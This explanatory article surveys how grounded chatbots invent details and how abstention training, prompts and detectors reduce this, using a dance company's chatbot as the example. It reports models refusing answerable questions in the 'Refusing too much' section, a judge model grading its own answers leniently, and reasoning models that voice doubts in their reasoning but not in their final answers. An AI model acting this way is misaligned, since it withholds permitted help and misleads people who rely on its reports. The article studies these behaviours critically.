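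| Test | What the model received | Unanswerable questions or parts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi | A short text that leaves out whole parts of the question | 0% and 6% |
| Setiawan, missing evidence | Five related passages without the answer | At most 3% |
| Chen and colleagues | Often passages with some of the needed facts, or a question written to fit the passage | 40.0–99.3% |

Two of these tests use HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two passages. Setiawan removed both passages, while Chen and colleagues replaced only one, so the models in their test still had half of the information needed to answer.

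*CLADE* (2026) presents more direct evidence that partial information makes models less likely to abstain. The researchers edited pages by either deleting the sentence with the answer or replacing the answer with a broader category, such as "bacterial pneumonia" in place of a specific type. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 481 questions. Compared with having no page at all, a page with the answer deleted raised the abstention rate by 28.5 percentage points, but a page with the category in its place raised it by only 14.7. In the pneumonia case, all five models tested picked a specific bacterial pneumonia from the options, and none abstained. The options may have encouraged this. In a smaller check without them, 17.5–45.0% of the answers gave just the category, as a careful reader would.

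The form of the answer may have mattered too. Setiawan's models had to enter "answer" or "abstain" in a field for every question. Even when he gave them no instruction about abstaining, they answered less than 4% of the questions with missing evidence, apart from one model that answered 26.7% on one test set. Setiawan used the field throughout, so its separate effect is unknown. Requiring an explicit decision still seems worth trying, because it takes almost no effort.

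The dance company's three passages lack only the dance, so they are more like those of Chen and colleagues. The company should add the instruction, but it shouldn't expect Mohammadi's 0%.

### Training a model to decline

A developer with access to a model's weights can also train it to say that it doesn't know. One of the simplest methods, R-Tuning, changes the fine-tuning data. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a version of it in *TruthRL* to compare with their own method. They had a model answer each training question 256 times. If it never gave the right answer, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the model on the edited data.

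Trust-Align, the method in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (2024), trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question. The better response in each pair either uses only information from the retrieved passages or is a refusal to answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce it.

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. These are the scores from the formula above with k = 1, so the model should learn to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

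Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on CRAG, a set of factual questions. With retrieved passages in the prompt, its wrong answers on CRAG fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and its correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Averaged over four test sets, wrong answers fell from 54.1% to 18.8%, while R-Tuning reduced them only to 48.8%. When the researchers penalised abstaining as heavily as a wrong answer, the model almost stopped abstaining, and 47.7% of its answers were wrong.

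They also varied the reward for abstaining. The second column of the table gives the threshold that follows from each reward, and the other columns give the results on CRAG.

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model grew more cautious as the threshold rose, as the formula predicts. Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but they rank the models by correct answers minus wrong ones, which assumes that k is 1. For any k above about 1.7, the version with a reward of +0.5 scores highest. With k = 4, all three versions score below zero, so a chatbot that declined every question would score higher than any of them.

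Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, made the threshold adjustable. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention a value c in between, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is greater than c. Setting c to 0.8 is equivalent to setting k to 4. They added a phrase to each training problem to match its value of c, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" for 0.8. One model learned all five levels of caution. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%. The share of problems solved at that setting was only 3.1 percentage points lower than for a model that had received no reward for abstaining.

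Ordinary reinforcement learning often failed to teach a model when to say that it does not know. In a maze task, a small network soon took the safe exit every time if doing so earned a reward of 0.3 or more. A model that always abstains in this way has no successes left to learn from. Arora and colleagues prevented this by basing the training on the logarithm of the success rate, which falls without limit as the rate approaches zero. Their mathematics problems had no source passages, but the same idea could be used to make a grounded chatbot more careful about wheelchair access than about costumes.

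Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, rewarded a model for correctly declaring whether the passages it was given contained enough evidence to answer the question. Half of the training examples included the supporting passages, and the other half replaced them with other, often related passages. The model earned 0.5 for using the right format, another 1 for a correct declaration, and more for quoting the right evidence and answering correctly. If the evidence was insufficient, it could still offer an answer from memory with a warning, but it earned nothing extra for that.

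The table shows how often three versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model, answered answerable questions correctly and recognised unanswerable ones. QASPER is a set of questions about scientific papers.

| Version | HotpotQA: answered correctly | HotpotQA: gap recognised | QASPER: answered correctly | QASPER: gap recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 89.5% | 60.8% | 78.8% | 42.2% |
| Trust-Align | 11.5% | 96.6% | 36.8% | 61.0% |
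| GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% | 74.3% | 74.9% |

GRACE clearly helped on QASPER, although the model still missed a quarter of the gaps in the information there and a third of those in HotpotQA. Missing a gap is what leads a chatbot to invent details. Trust-Align made the model so cautious that it answered few of the HotpotQA questions correctly. That result may be unfair to Trust-Align, because it comes from a rival team that added its own worked examples to the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also lacked the computing power to repeat their experiments or try larger models.

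### Memory or passages

Chen and colleagues object that this kind of training teaches a model the limits of its own knowledge rather than how to judge the passages. A model rewarded for every correct answer may learn to answer questions on familiar subjects whatever the passages contain, which would be a serious fault in a grounded chatbot.

The objection fits R-Tuning well, because R-Tuning's labels depend on what one particular model gets right, but it fits TruthRL only partly. When the prompt includes passages, the model's success depends on them, so training can teach it to use them. But the model still gets the full point when it answers from memory with a fact that the passages lack.

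Chen and colleagues also list GRACE, but the objection seems mistaken there because GRACE's reward depends on whether the supporting passages are present. The GRACE researchers collected passages with several search programs and divided the questions at random for each program, so the same question can appear with its evidence in one example and without it in another. The model therefore can't use its familiarity with the subject to tell whether the evidence is present.

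Chen and colleagues' evidence is also indirect. They cite the four methods that did little better than chance on NeoQA's invented news stories, but those methods don't train a model to abstain. A better test would remove the key passage both from invented stories and from stories the model knows. If the objection is right, a model trained to abstain would do so on the invented stories but answer questions about the familiar ones from memory.

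Their practical objections are stronger. A developer has to repeat the training for every new model, and later training for other purposes can weaken the effect. A museum that rents a commercial model can't choose the training objective.

### Reasoning models

The training that makes models better at reasoning can make them worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer directly. Some rest on a false premise. Others lack a necessary detail, as when someone gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

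Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions they were based on, even in mathematics and science. Giving them more room to reason made them more accurate but generally no better at abstaining, and sometimes worse. Their written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. This resembles Nguyen and colleagues' finding that models have a signal that something is missing but often answer anyway.

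A prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model. The models in *AbstentionBench* are now old, and the small judge model that graded them agreed with human labels only 88% of the time, so small differences between models mean little. But *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven reasoning models with versions that lack reasoning training and also finds that the reasoning models are worse at abstaining. They reasoned for at least as long about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones.

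Other studies suggest that the problem lies in what training rewards, not in reasoning itself. According to *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to say so. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026), further reinforcement learning raised one Qwen3 model's abstention rate on questions with missing information from 21.1% to 63.6%, and a DeepSeek model's from 18.6% to 52.7%. Both models still noticed missing information more often than they declined to answer.

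*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that a single training example can change when a reasoning model abstains. If so little training is enough, a developer's next update could presumably undo the change as easily. An institution that rents a model would therefore have to retest it after each update.

### Refusing too much

A model can score well on unanswerable questions by refusing often. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) therefore also counts refusals of questions that the passages do answer. Its questions are about fictional companies and people, so that models can't answer from memory. The table averages each model's results in Japanese and English.

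| Model | Handled missing or faulty evidence correctly | Refused an answerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.8% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.5% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.7% | 21.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of the 15 models at recognising inadequate evidence, but it also refused 20 of the 54 answerable questions in English. GPT-5 was nearly as good and refused far fewer. Llama often missed inadequate evidence and also refused many answerable questions, so frequent refusals don't show good judgment. The question set is small, and newer models have replaced the ones named here, but a company choosing a model today faces the same trade-off.

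Some of the refusals happened simply because tables had been broken up. When Itai and colleagues split large tables into chunks and shuffled them, as a search system might, nearly all the models failed to find the relevant figures and often declined to answer, although the evidence was there. Keeping tables whole would help more here than changing the model.

Newer models still differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight of them multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct answer was among the options, the Gemini models abstained about 6% of the time, the Claude models 36.1–48.5% and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average, so most of the models' caution had little to do with whether the correct answer was available. Astra's high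 rate is surprising because Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's Astra models guess freely when they don't know a fact, so a model that is cautious on one test may not be cautious on another.

Instructions can also make a chatbot refuse questions it could answer. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) reports a small experiment with older OpenAI models, in which an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o from inventing answers but also made it refuse one of ten answerable questions. A separate program that blocked inconsistent or poorly supported answers let through the answers to all ten. But it also let through seven of ten answers to questions on which the sources disagreed, because the model had consistently picked one side. Using both stopped the invented answers, but the mistaken refusal remained.

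### A partial answer

Visitors dislike refusals, and a chatbot can often avoid refusing completely by treating each part of an answer separately. The dance company's passages don't describe the character's dance, but they do mention her return in the second act. A good reply would be: "She returns in the second act, but the passages I found don't describe what she dances there. The costume notes mention a grey coat, though not which scenes she wears it in. The company may be able to tell you more."

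Each sentence stays within the evidence. The phrase "the passages I found" leaves open what the rest of the archive contains, the remark about the coat doesn't add it to a scene where nobody has placed it, and the suggestion to ask the company doesn't imply that someone there will know.

Mohammadi's rules count even a hedged guess, such as "she probably dances a slow solo", as an unsupported claim. The formula also gives a higher expected score for leaving the guess out. If her return in the second act is certain, stating it earns 1 point. With k = 4, adding a guess that has a 30% chance of being right lowers the expected total to −1.5.

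The supported parts of a reply must also preserve the source's uncertainty. If the synopsis says only that the character "seems to" forgive her brother, the reply has to keep "seems to". A chatbot can be instructed to keep such qualifiers, but in Mohammadi's pilot, dropping them was the kind of error that most often persisted despite the instruction.

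## Checking an answer against its source

Some invented details will reach the finished answer even with a good instruction and a cautious model. A separate program can look for them before the visitor sees the answer. It can compare the answer with the retrieved passages or with other answers the model gives to the same question, or it can examine the model's internal activity while the model writes.

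### Claim by claim

Comparing an answer with its passages depends on entailment. A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage also has to accept the claim. "She wears a grey coat" entails "She wears a coat", but it doesn't entail "She wears a grey coat in the second act".

Most answers make several claims, and some may have support while others don't. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, therefore have a language model check an answer in two steps. The model first breaks the answer into short statements, then decides for each one whether it follows from the passages. The answer's faithfulness score is

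F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number the model judges to be supported.

Suppose the dance company's chatbot answers, "She returns in the second act and dances a slow solo in her grey coat." If we split this answer carefully, we get three claims.

| Claim | What the passages contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| She returns in the second act. | The synopsis says so. | Supported |
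| She dances a slow solo there. | No passage describes her dancing. | Unsupported |
| She wears her grey coat for the solo. | The costume note describes the coat but names no scene. | Unsupported |

The score is 1/3, but the model can easily misstate the third claim. If it shortens the claim to "She wears a grey coat", the costume note supports it and the score doubles to 2/3, although the answer hasn't changed. The average can also hide a serious error. An answer with nine accurate details and one invented solo would score 0.9, so staff need to see which claim failed.

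Es and colleagues tested the method on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. It had to pick the more faithful of two answers, and it agreed with human annotators 95% of the time. But ChatGPT had written one answer with the page in its prompt and the other without, so the difference was probably easy to spot. The method did much worse on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, the corpus of hallucinations that Niu and colleagues labelled by hand. *LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) reports that the method caught 41.9% of the answers that contained a hallucination, and that only 31.2% of the answers it flagged actually contained one.

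*MiniCheck* (2024) replaces the large language model with a small one trained only to check whether a given document supports a given sentence. To train it, the researchers had GPT-4 write documents in which a fact followed only from two sentences together, then write versions with one of the two missing. The claim about the coat has much the same fault, because the passages mention the coat and the second act but don't connect them.

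The researchers tested the model on ten data sets with human labels. Its balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on supported and unsupported claims, was 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Running the whole test cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Both models still made many mistakes, and guessing would have scored 50%.

Splitting sentences into smaller facts hardly affected accuracy in these tests. It raised GPT-4's score by 0.3 points, lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 1.4, and made checking two to four times as expensive. Splitting does help locate errors. In one example, a summary says that airlines blame delays on weather and labour problems but that experts disagree. In the source, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. Checking the whole sentence can show that it contains an error, but not that the error is in the part about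 weather.

MiniCheck also assumes that a single document can support each claim. Suppose the synopsis says the character returns in the second act, and a separate note says that everybody in that act wears grey. Together they imply that she returns in grey, but a program that reads them one at a time would flag the claim as unsupported. Joining the passages before the check solves this, as long as the combined text isn't too long for the model.

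Kovács and Recski's detector, LettuceDetect, skips the splitting. They trained a 396-million-parameter model on RAGTruth's human labels. It reads the passages, the question and the answer together and estimates the probability that each token of the answer is unsupported. Neighbouring tokens above 0.5 form a highlighted phrase, which here should be "dances a slow solo". The model can process 30 to 60 answers a second on one graphics processor. On RAGTruth's question-answering test, it caught 75.0% of the answers with a hallucination, and 65.9% of its flags were right. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) has since extended the method to Danish and Icelandic, so a museum in Copenhagen could try it.

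A support check cannot find errors in the documents themselves. "The performance lasts 90 minutes" passes because the out-of-date programme note entails it. A check against the three retrieved passages will also flag a claim that only another page of the archive supports. That seems right, since the model never received that page and so had no basis for the claim.

### Asking the same question again

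A consistency check doesn't use the passages as evidence. It relies on the idea that a model will repeat a fact it has learned but will guess differently each time it guesses. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure this variation. Their program puts the same question to the model several times, usually ten, and lets chance pick among the likely tokens. A second model then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "She dances a slow solo" and "She dances alone, slowly" would probably share a group. The semantic entropy is

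SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. The simplest estimate of P(c) is the share of the sampled answers in that group.

| Ten answers about the second act | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different dances | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |
| Six slow solos, three duets, one "she doesn't dance" | −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.90 |
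| Ten slow solos | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |

The chatbot can decline to answer when the entropy exceeds a chosen limit. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the answer into claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method had an AUROC of 0.790, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and an entropy based on wording instead of meaning scored 0.691. But the researchers withheld the source passages because the models made too few errors with them, so the results may not hold for a grounded chatbot.

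The grouping can also go wrong. When some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, the program treated them as disagreeing.

The last row of the table is a more serious problem, because a guess that the model repeats every time has an entropy of zero, just like a well-known fact. This can happen even when the model isn't certain. If it has a 95% chance of describing a slow solo on each attempt, all ten attempts will agree about 60% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address consistent errors.

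When a model hallucinates, its sampled answers often all have the same meaning. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) measured how often this happened, and the share of hallucinated questions ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries. Word-for-word repetition is rarer. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small Llama model gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD.

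The probabilities of individual tokens can reveal some of the remaining guesses. On six of the seven data sets, when all the sampled answers agreed, the model was typically less certain of its words in hallucinated answers than in sound ones. But on those six, between 21% and 56% of these hallucinated answers looked more certain than the typical sound one. Another approach is to train the model to vary its answers more when it is uncertain, which requires access to its weights. A tester can also rephrase the question, but Kim and colleagues define a confabulation as an error that persists through rephrasing.

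Even a perfect consistency check would not be enough for a grounded chatbot. If the model learned from old interviews that the choreographer trained in Rotterdam, it will give that answer every time, and the answer will pass even though none of the company's documents support it.

### Looking inside the model

Internal checks measure how much an answer draws on the passages and how much on the model's memory. They need access to the network's activity, which the developers of commercial models rarely provide.

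In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) took two measurements as a Llama 2 model produced each token. The first was of attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each head, the researchers took the 10% of passage tokens that received the most attention and calculated how similar their internal representation was to that of the new token. A high score suggests that the passages influenced the answer. The second was of feed-forward modules, which store much of a model's parametric knowledge. The researchers compared the model's next-word predictions before and after each module. A large change suggests a strong contribution from memory.

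Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 scored higher on average for accurate answers than for hallucinated ones. Some later feed-forward modules contributed more in the hallucinated answers. Disturbing these components affected the model's predictions more than disturbing others did, so the link is probably causal. ReDeEP combines the two measurements into one score. The same team built a corrective tool that strengthens the heads and weakens the modules while the model writes.

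The team focused on cases where the passages are accurate and relevant but the model fails to use them properly. The solo is different because the passages don't describe any dancing the model could have copied. The answer does use the passages for the coat and the second act, which could make it look well grounded.

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) work backwards from the finished answer. Their program traces each token back through the network to work out how much each earlier token contributed to it. It then groups tokens into fragments of text, leaves out words that only hold a sentence together, and links each fragment of the answer to the fragments that contributed most to it. The fragment about the character's return should lead back to the synopsis, while invented fragments tend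 to lead back to the model's own earlier words. A small classifier checks whether each fragment agrees with its sources, and the answer fails if too many fragments don't.

Results in this field usually take the form of an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (the share of errors caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Hu and colleagues report F1 scores of 76.6% and 81.8% on RAGTruth answers from two Llama 2 models, higher than every method they compared. However, when discussing how strict to make the detector, they treat recall as the share of *correct* answers it accepts. If the F1 scores use that definition too, they are less impressive, because 590 of the 989 answers in the larger model's data were correct, and a program that accepted every answer would score about 75%. The method is also slow because it has to trace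 every token back through the network.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The most useful recent comparison is *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, which ran several detectors on the same data. One of the data sets, HaluEval, contains wrong answers that researchers told a model to produce. The errors in RAGTruth and in the team's own set, TRIVIA+, arose naturally when models answered questions from supplied passages. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

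| Detector | HaluEval (planted errors) | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Mistral model fine-tuned on each set | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge model | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| SelfCheckGPT, a consistency check, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |
| ReDeEP with a small Llama 2 model | not tested | 0.630 | 0.535 |

The fine-tuned model is nearly perfect on planted errors but mediocre on natural ones. Planted errors seem to differ from ordinary answers in style as well as content, and a detector can learn the style. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, tried to remove such differences, and their detectors averaged 0.938 on artificial errors. But the errors they planted were nonsensical replies, mixed-up names and irrelevant content, none of which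 is much like a plausible solo. A vendor's claim of 95% accuracy therefore means little unless the vendor says where the errors came from.

SelfCheckGPT scored low on RAGTruth because it flagged too many answers. Its results imply that it flagged more than three quarters of them. The comparison may be unfair to consistency checking, because the repeated answers came from Claude rather than from the models that wrote the originals.

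Both models also did worse on longer source texts. On TRIVIA+, the judge model's F1 score fell from 0.712 for texts under 1,000 characters to 0.621 for those over 5,000, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.725 to 0.504. The Warsaw chatbot put three chunks of up to 5,000 characters each into its prompt, so many of its answers could have had source texts over 5,000 characters. ReDeEP couldn't process 14–22% of the TRIVIA+ answers because the passages were too long.

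People also find the task difficult. After two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right only about 77% of the time, so the team combined up to six opinions on each sentence.

The detectors in this comparison use models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports that Jev, a newer detector, scored an AUROC of 0.880 on RAGTruth when the researchers gave it a question written specifically for this kind of error. With a general question, it scored 0.788. On the hardest part of the collection used to test MiniCheck, it scored 0.755. Some of its mistakes would be frustrating in a public chatbot. In one conversation, the chatbot's last reply mentioned a false detail only to retract it, but Jev still flagged a hallucination. The researchers attribute this to the wording of their question, which left room for Jev to count the chatbot's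 earlier acceptance of the detail.

### How many flags are right

A detector's usefulness also depends on how often the chatbot makes things up. Suppose the dance company's chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 50 of them contain an unsupported claim. A detector that catches 80% of these will correctly flag 40 answers. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 950, it adds 95 false alarms. About 30% of its 135 flags are then right, and it misses 10 answers that contain an unsupported claim.

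In general, if b is the share of answers that are unsupported, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of sound answers it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

With the same detector, the result varies a great deal:

| Unsupported answers per 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
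| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

When a company improves its chatbot so that it makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the error detector's flags are correct, even though the detector is as good as before. For the same reason, the detector's precision on a test set full of errors is a poor guide to its precision in use.

The imaginary detector is also fairly realistic. Results published by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues imply that, on RAGTruth, the fine-tuned model caught 70% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged about 9% of the rest. The judge model caught 86% but wrongly flagged about 20% of the rest. At those rates, the judge model would flag 238 of the company's 1,000 answers, 43 of them correctly.

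The company can send the 135 flagged answers to a second detector. If the second is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, 32 correct flags and about 10 false alarms remain, so more than three quarters of the flags are right. But the company then misses 18 unsupported answers instead of 10. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two language models often misjudge the same sentence.

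### Can a judge model be trusted?

Many of these methods, and many of the tests that evaluate them, rely on a judge model. A judge's reliability is usually measured by how often it agrees with people, but this can be misleading. If 5% of answers are unsupported, a program that approves everything agrees with a perfect human checker 95% of the time. The imaginary detector catches 40 of the 50 errors but agrees only 89.5% of the time.

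Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The program that approves everything gets 0, the detector gets 0.39, and perfect agreement would be 1.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) applied kappa to about 541,000 judgments by 21 judge models, most of which were choices of the better of two answers. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of such comparisons, even judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.5. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. But with that figure, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentage leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, which probably explains much of the gap. Their general advice to report kappa is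 still sound.

Consistency doesn't prove that a judge is accurate either. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Rankings also changed from test to test. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth out of 21 on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.875, which is encouraging because whether a passage supports a claim is closer to a question of fact than of taste. But none of the three tests involved checking claims against passages, and the researchers switched off the judges' step-by-step reasoning.

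In Mohammadi's pilot, Claude Haiku graded its own answers more generously than a stronger model did, which may be favouritism. Not every model does this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), GPT-5.4 marked answers more harshly than human experts did, and on average it was harsher on its own answers than on other models'. It also ranked 15 models in almost the same order as a RAGAS measure that compares answers with a reference answer. Averages over hundreds of answers can therefore be fairly reliable even if many individual verdicts are wrong, so a judge model is safer for comparing two versions of a chatbot than for deciding whether a single answer to a visitor is sound.

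Using a judge's verdicts to test other detectors is riskier. When Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues replaced the human labels on TRIVIA+ with labels from a language model, one detector's F1 score rose from 0.692 to 0.929, even though the detector hadn't improved. It was also a language model, and presumably made many of the same mistakes as the one that supplied the labels.

Replacing the judge with a newer model doesn't always help, according to *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026). It also makes old and new scores hard to compare. A company that changes its judge should have the new one regrade some of the old answers.

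### After a claim is flagged

The chatbot can delete the flagged claim, rewrite it, search again or decline to answer. All of these take time, so the system has to hold back the answer until the check is done. A chatbot that displays or speaks each word as the model produces it can only correct itself afterwards.

Deleting unsupported claims is quick and adds nothing new, but claims often depend on one another. If the program removes "She dances a slow solo" and leaves "She wears her grey coat for it", the second sentence no longer makes sense. If it removes both, the visitor learns only that the character returns in the second act and may not realise that the question about her dance wasn't answered. The reply needs a sentence saying that the passages don't describe the dance.

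To rewrite a flagged claim, the program gives the model the claim and the passages and prompts it for a version that the passages support. This works best for claims that the model has strengthened. It can change "She forgives her brother" back to "She seems to forgive her brother" because the synopsis contains the right wording. The passages have no right wording for the solo, so the model may replace that claim with something vaguer, such as "She expresses her grief through movement". The program therefore has to check the rewritten answer again.

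Another search makes sense if the first one may have missed an answer in the archive. The program should search with the visitor's question and be careful about using the flagged claim as a query. A search for "slow solo in the second act" could bring up a solo from another production, which the model might treat as confirmation. If the dance still doesn't turn up, the chatbot should decline to answer that part of the question.

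The false alarms affect which response makes sense. In the example, automatic deletion would damage 95 sound answers to repair 40 bad ones. That may be acceptable for questions about wheelchair access, but for questions about costumes, a second check or another search seems better because it might leave a sound answer intact.

### Quotations and citations

A designer can also restrict what the model writes by requiring a source for every claim. In *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*, Shanivendra (2026) built such a system for questions about American tax documents. The system must cite a document and page for each statement, and it declines to answer if the evidence is insufficient. It searches only text extracted from the original documents, not model-written summaries, because a summary might omit an important qualification. Shanivendra reports far fewer unsupported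 claims as a result.

If a chatbot must quote its source, an ordinary program can check, without a judge model, that the quoted words appear in the document. This reliably catches invented quotations.

It doesn't catch a real quotation attached to the wrong claim. The dance company's chatbot might answer: "She dances a slow solo in her 'grey coat' (costume notes, page 3)." Page 3 describes the coat in those words but doesn't support the solo, which a visitor who looks up the page may still take on trust. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) describes a measure meant for this problem. It splits an answer into small claims and checks each one against the sources cited for it, so it would reject the solo even though the coat is supported. This is another entailment check, and the program that does it will make the same sorts of mistakes as any other support check.

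A quotation can also mislead by being too short. If the synopsis says that "she seems to forgive her brother", the chatbot could write that she is ready to "forgive her brother", and the quoted words would still match the source exactly. Requiring the chatbot to quote whole sentences would prevent this but make its answers clumsier.

The rule also needs an exception for statements that information is missing. "The passages I found don't describe her dance" is the most useful thing the chatbot can tell this visitor, but a system that requires a citation for every statement would block it, because no document contains a sentence that supports it.

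## Invention when the chatbot plays a character

The dance company might also let visitors talk to the character herself. A check that blocks every unsupported claim would block most of her conversation. If a child asks whether she has any pets, no document contains the answer, and replying that the documents don't say would spoil the fun. But the same persona could tell the child about a solo that doesn't exist. Whether an invented detail is an error depends on what it describes and whether the visitor knows it is invented.

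### The production, the story and the game

"She dances a slow solo in the second act" is a claim about a real production, and anyone with a ticket can check it. The choreography determines the correct answer to the visitor's question, but the chatbot doesn't have that information.

Some questions about a story have no answer at all. The philosopher David Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, explained why by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Slightly simplified, his rule is

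"in story f, A" is true if and only if A is true in all the worlds most like ours where someone tells f as known fact

Conan Doyle never mentions that Sherlock Holmes has two nostrils, but it is true in the stories, because a world where Holmes had only one would differ from ours in a way the stories don't require. Inspector Lestrade's blood type varies among the closest worlds, so "Lestrade has type A blood" is neither true nor false in the stories. Lewis gives a second version of the rule, which replaces our world with the world as the story's original community believed it was. That version seems better for an old tale whose first audience believed in ghosts.

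By this rule the company's character has two feet, although the synopsis doesn't mention them. The rule probably leaves open whether her mother is still alive. A chatbot with the whole story in its prompt can say that the story doesn't settle whether her mother is alive, but it can't say the same about the dance.

The steps may not belong to the story in any case. In many ballets the characters are grieving or quarrelling, and the dancing is only how the company shows it. (Giselle is an exception, because she loves to dance in the story too.)

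Improvising in a role is another separate case. An actor who stays in character while chatting with children after a show, and mentions a cat, isn't reporting anything about the production or the plot.

| The chatbot's sentence | What it is about | If the documents don't cover it |
|---|---|---|
| "She dances a slow solo in the second act." | The production | There is an answer, but the chatbot doesn't have it |
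| "Her mother is dead." | The story | There may be no answer |
| "I have a cat, and she hates my brother." | Only the game between chatbot and visitor | The chatbot can make something up, as long as the visitor knows it is a game |

A sentence stays in the same row when "she" changes to "I." "I dance a slow solo in the second act" is still about the production, and the visitor may still buy a ticket to see it.

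Sometimes invention is the purpose. In *Text2Tradition*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) built a system that turns a written story into a new sequence of Thai classical dance. They recorded experts performing all 59 movements of Mae Bot Yai, a traditional repertoire that Thai choreographers use as a kind of alphabet. GPT-4o chooses and orders movements to fit the user's story, and can adjust them according to six principles that the choreographer Pichet Klunchun drew from the tradition. When a user asked for *Star Wars*, the system represented the destruction of the Death Star with an elephant destroying a shed.

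The elephant isn't a hallucination, because the user asked for something new and the system doesn't claim that the sequence already existed. Similarly, "a slow solo in a grey coat" would be a good suggestion to a choreographer who wanted ideas. But a museum label that presented the elephant sequence as a historical dance would be wrong. The system could also make a factual mistake about what a movement traditionally means.

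### Does a role excuse invention?

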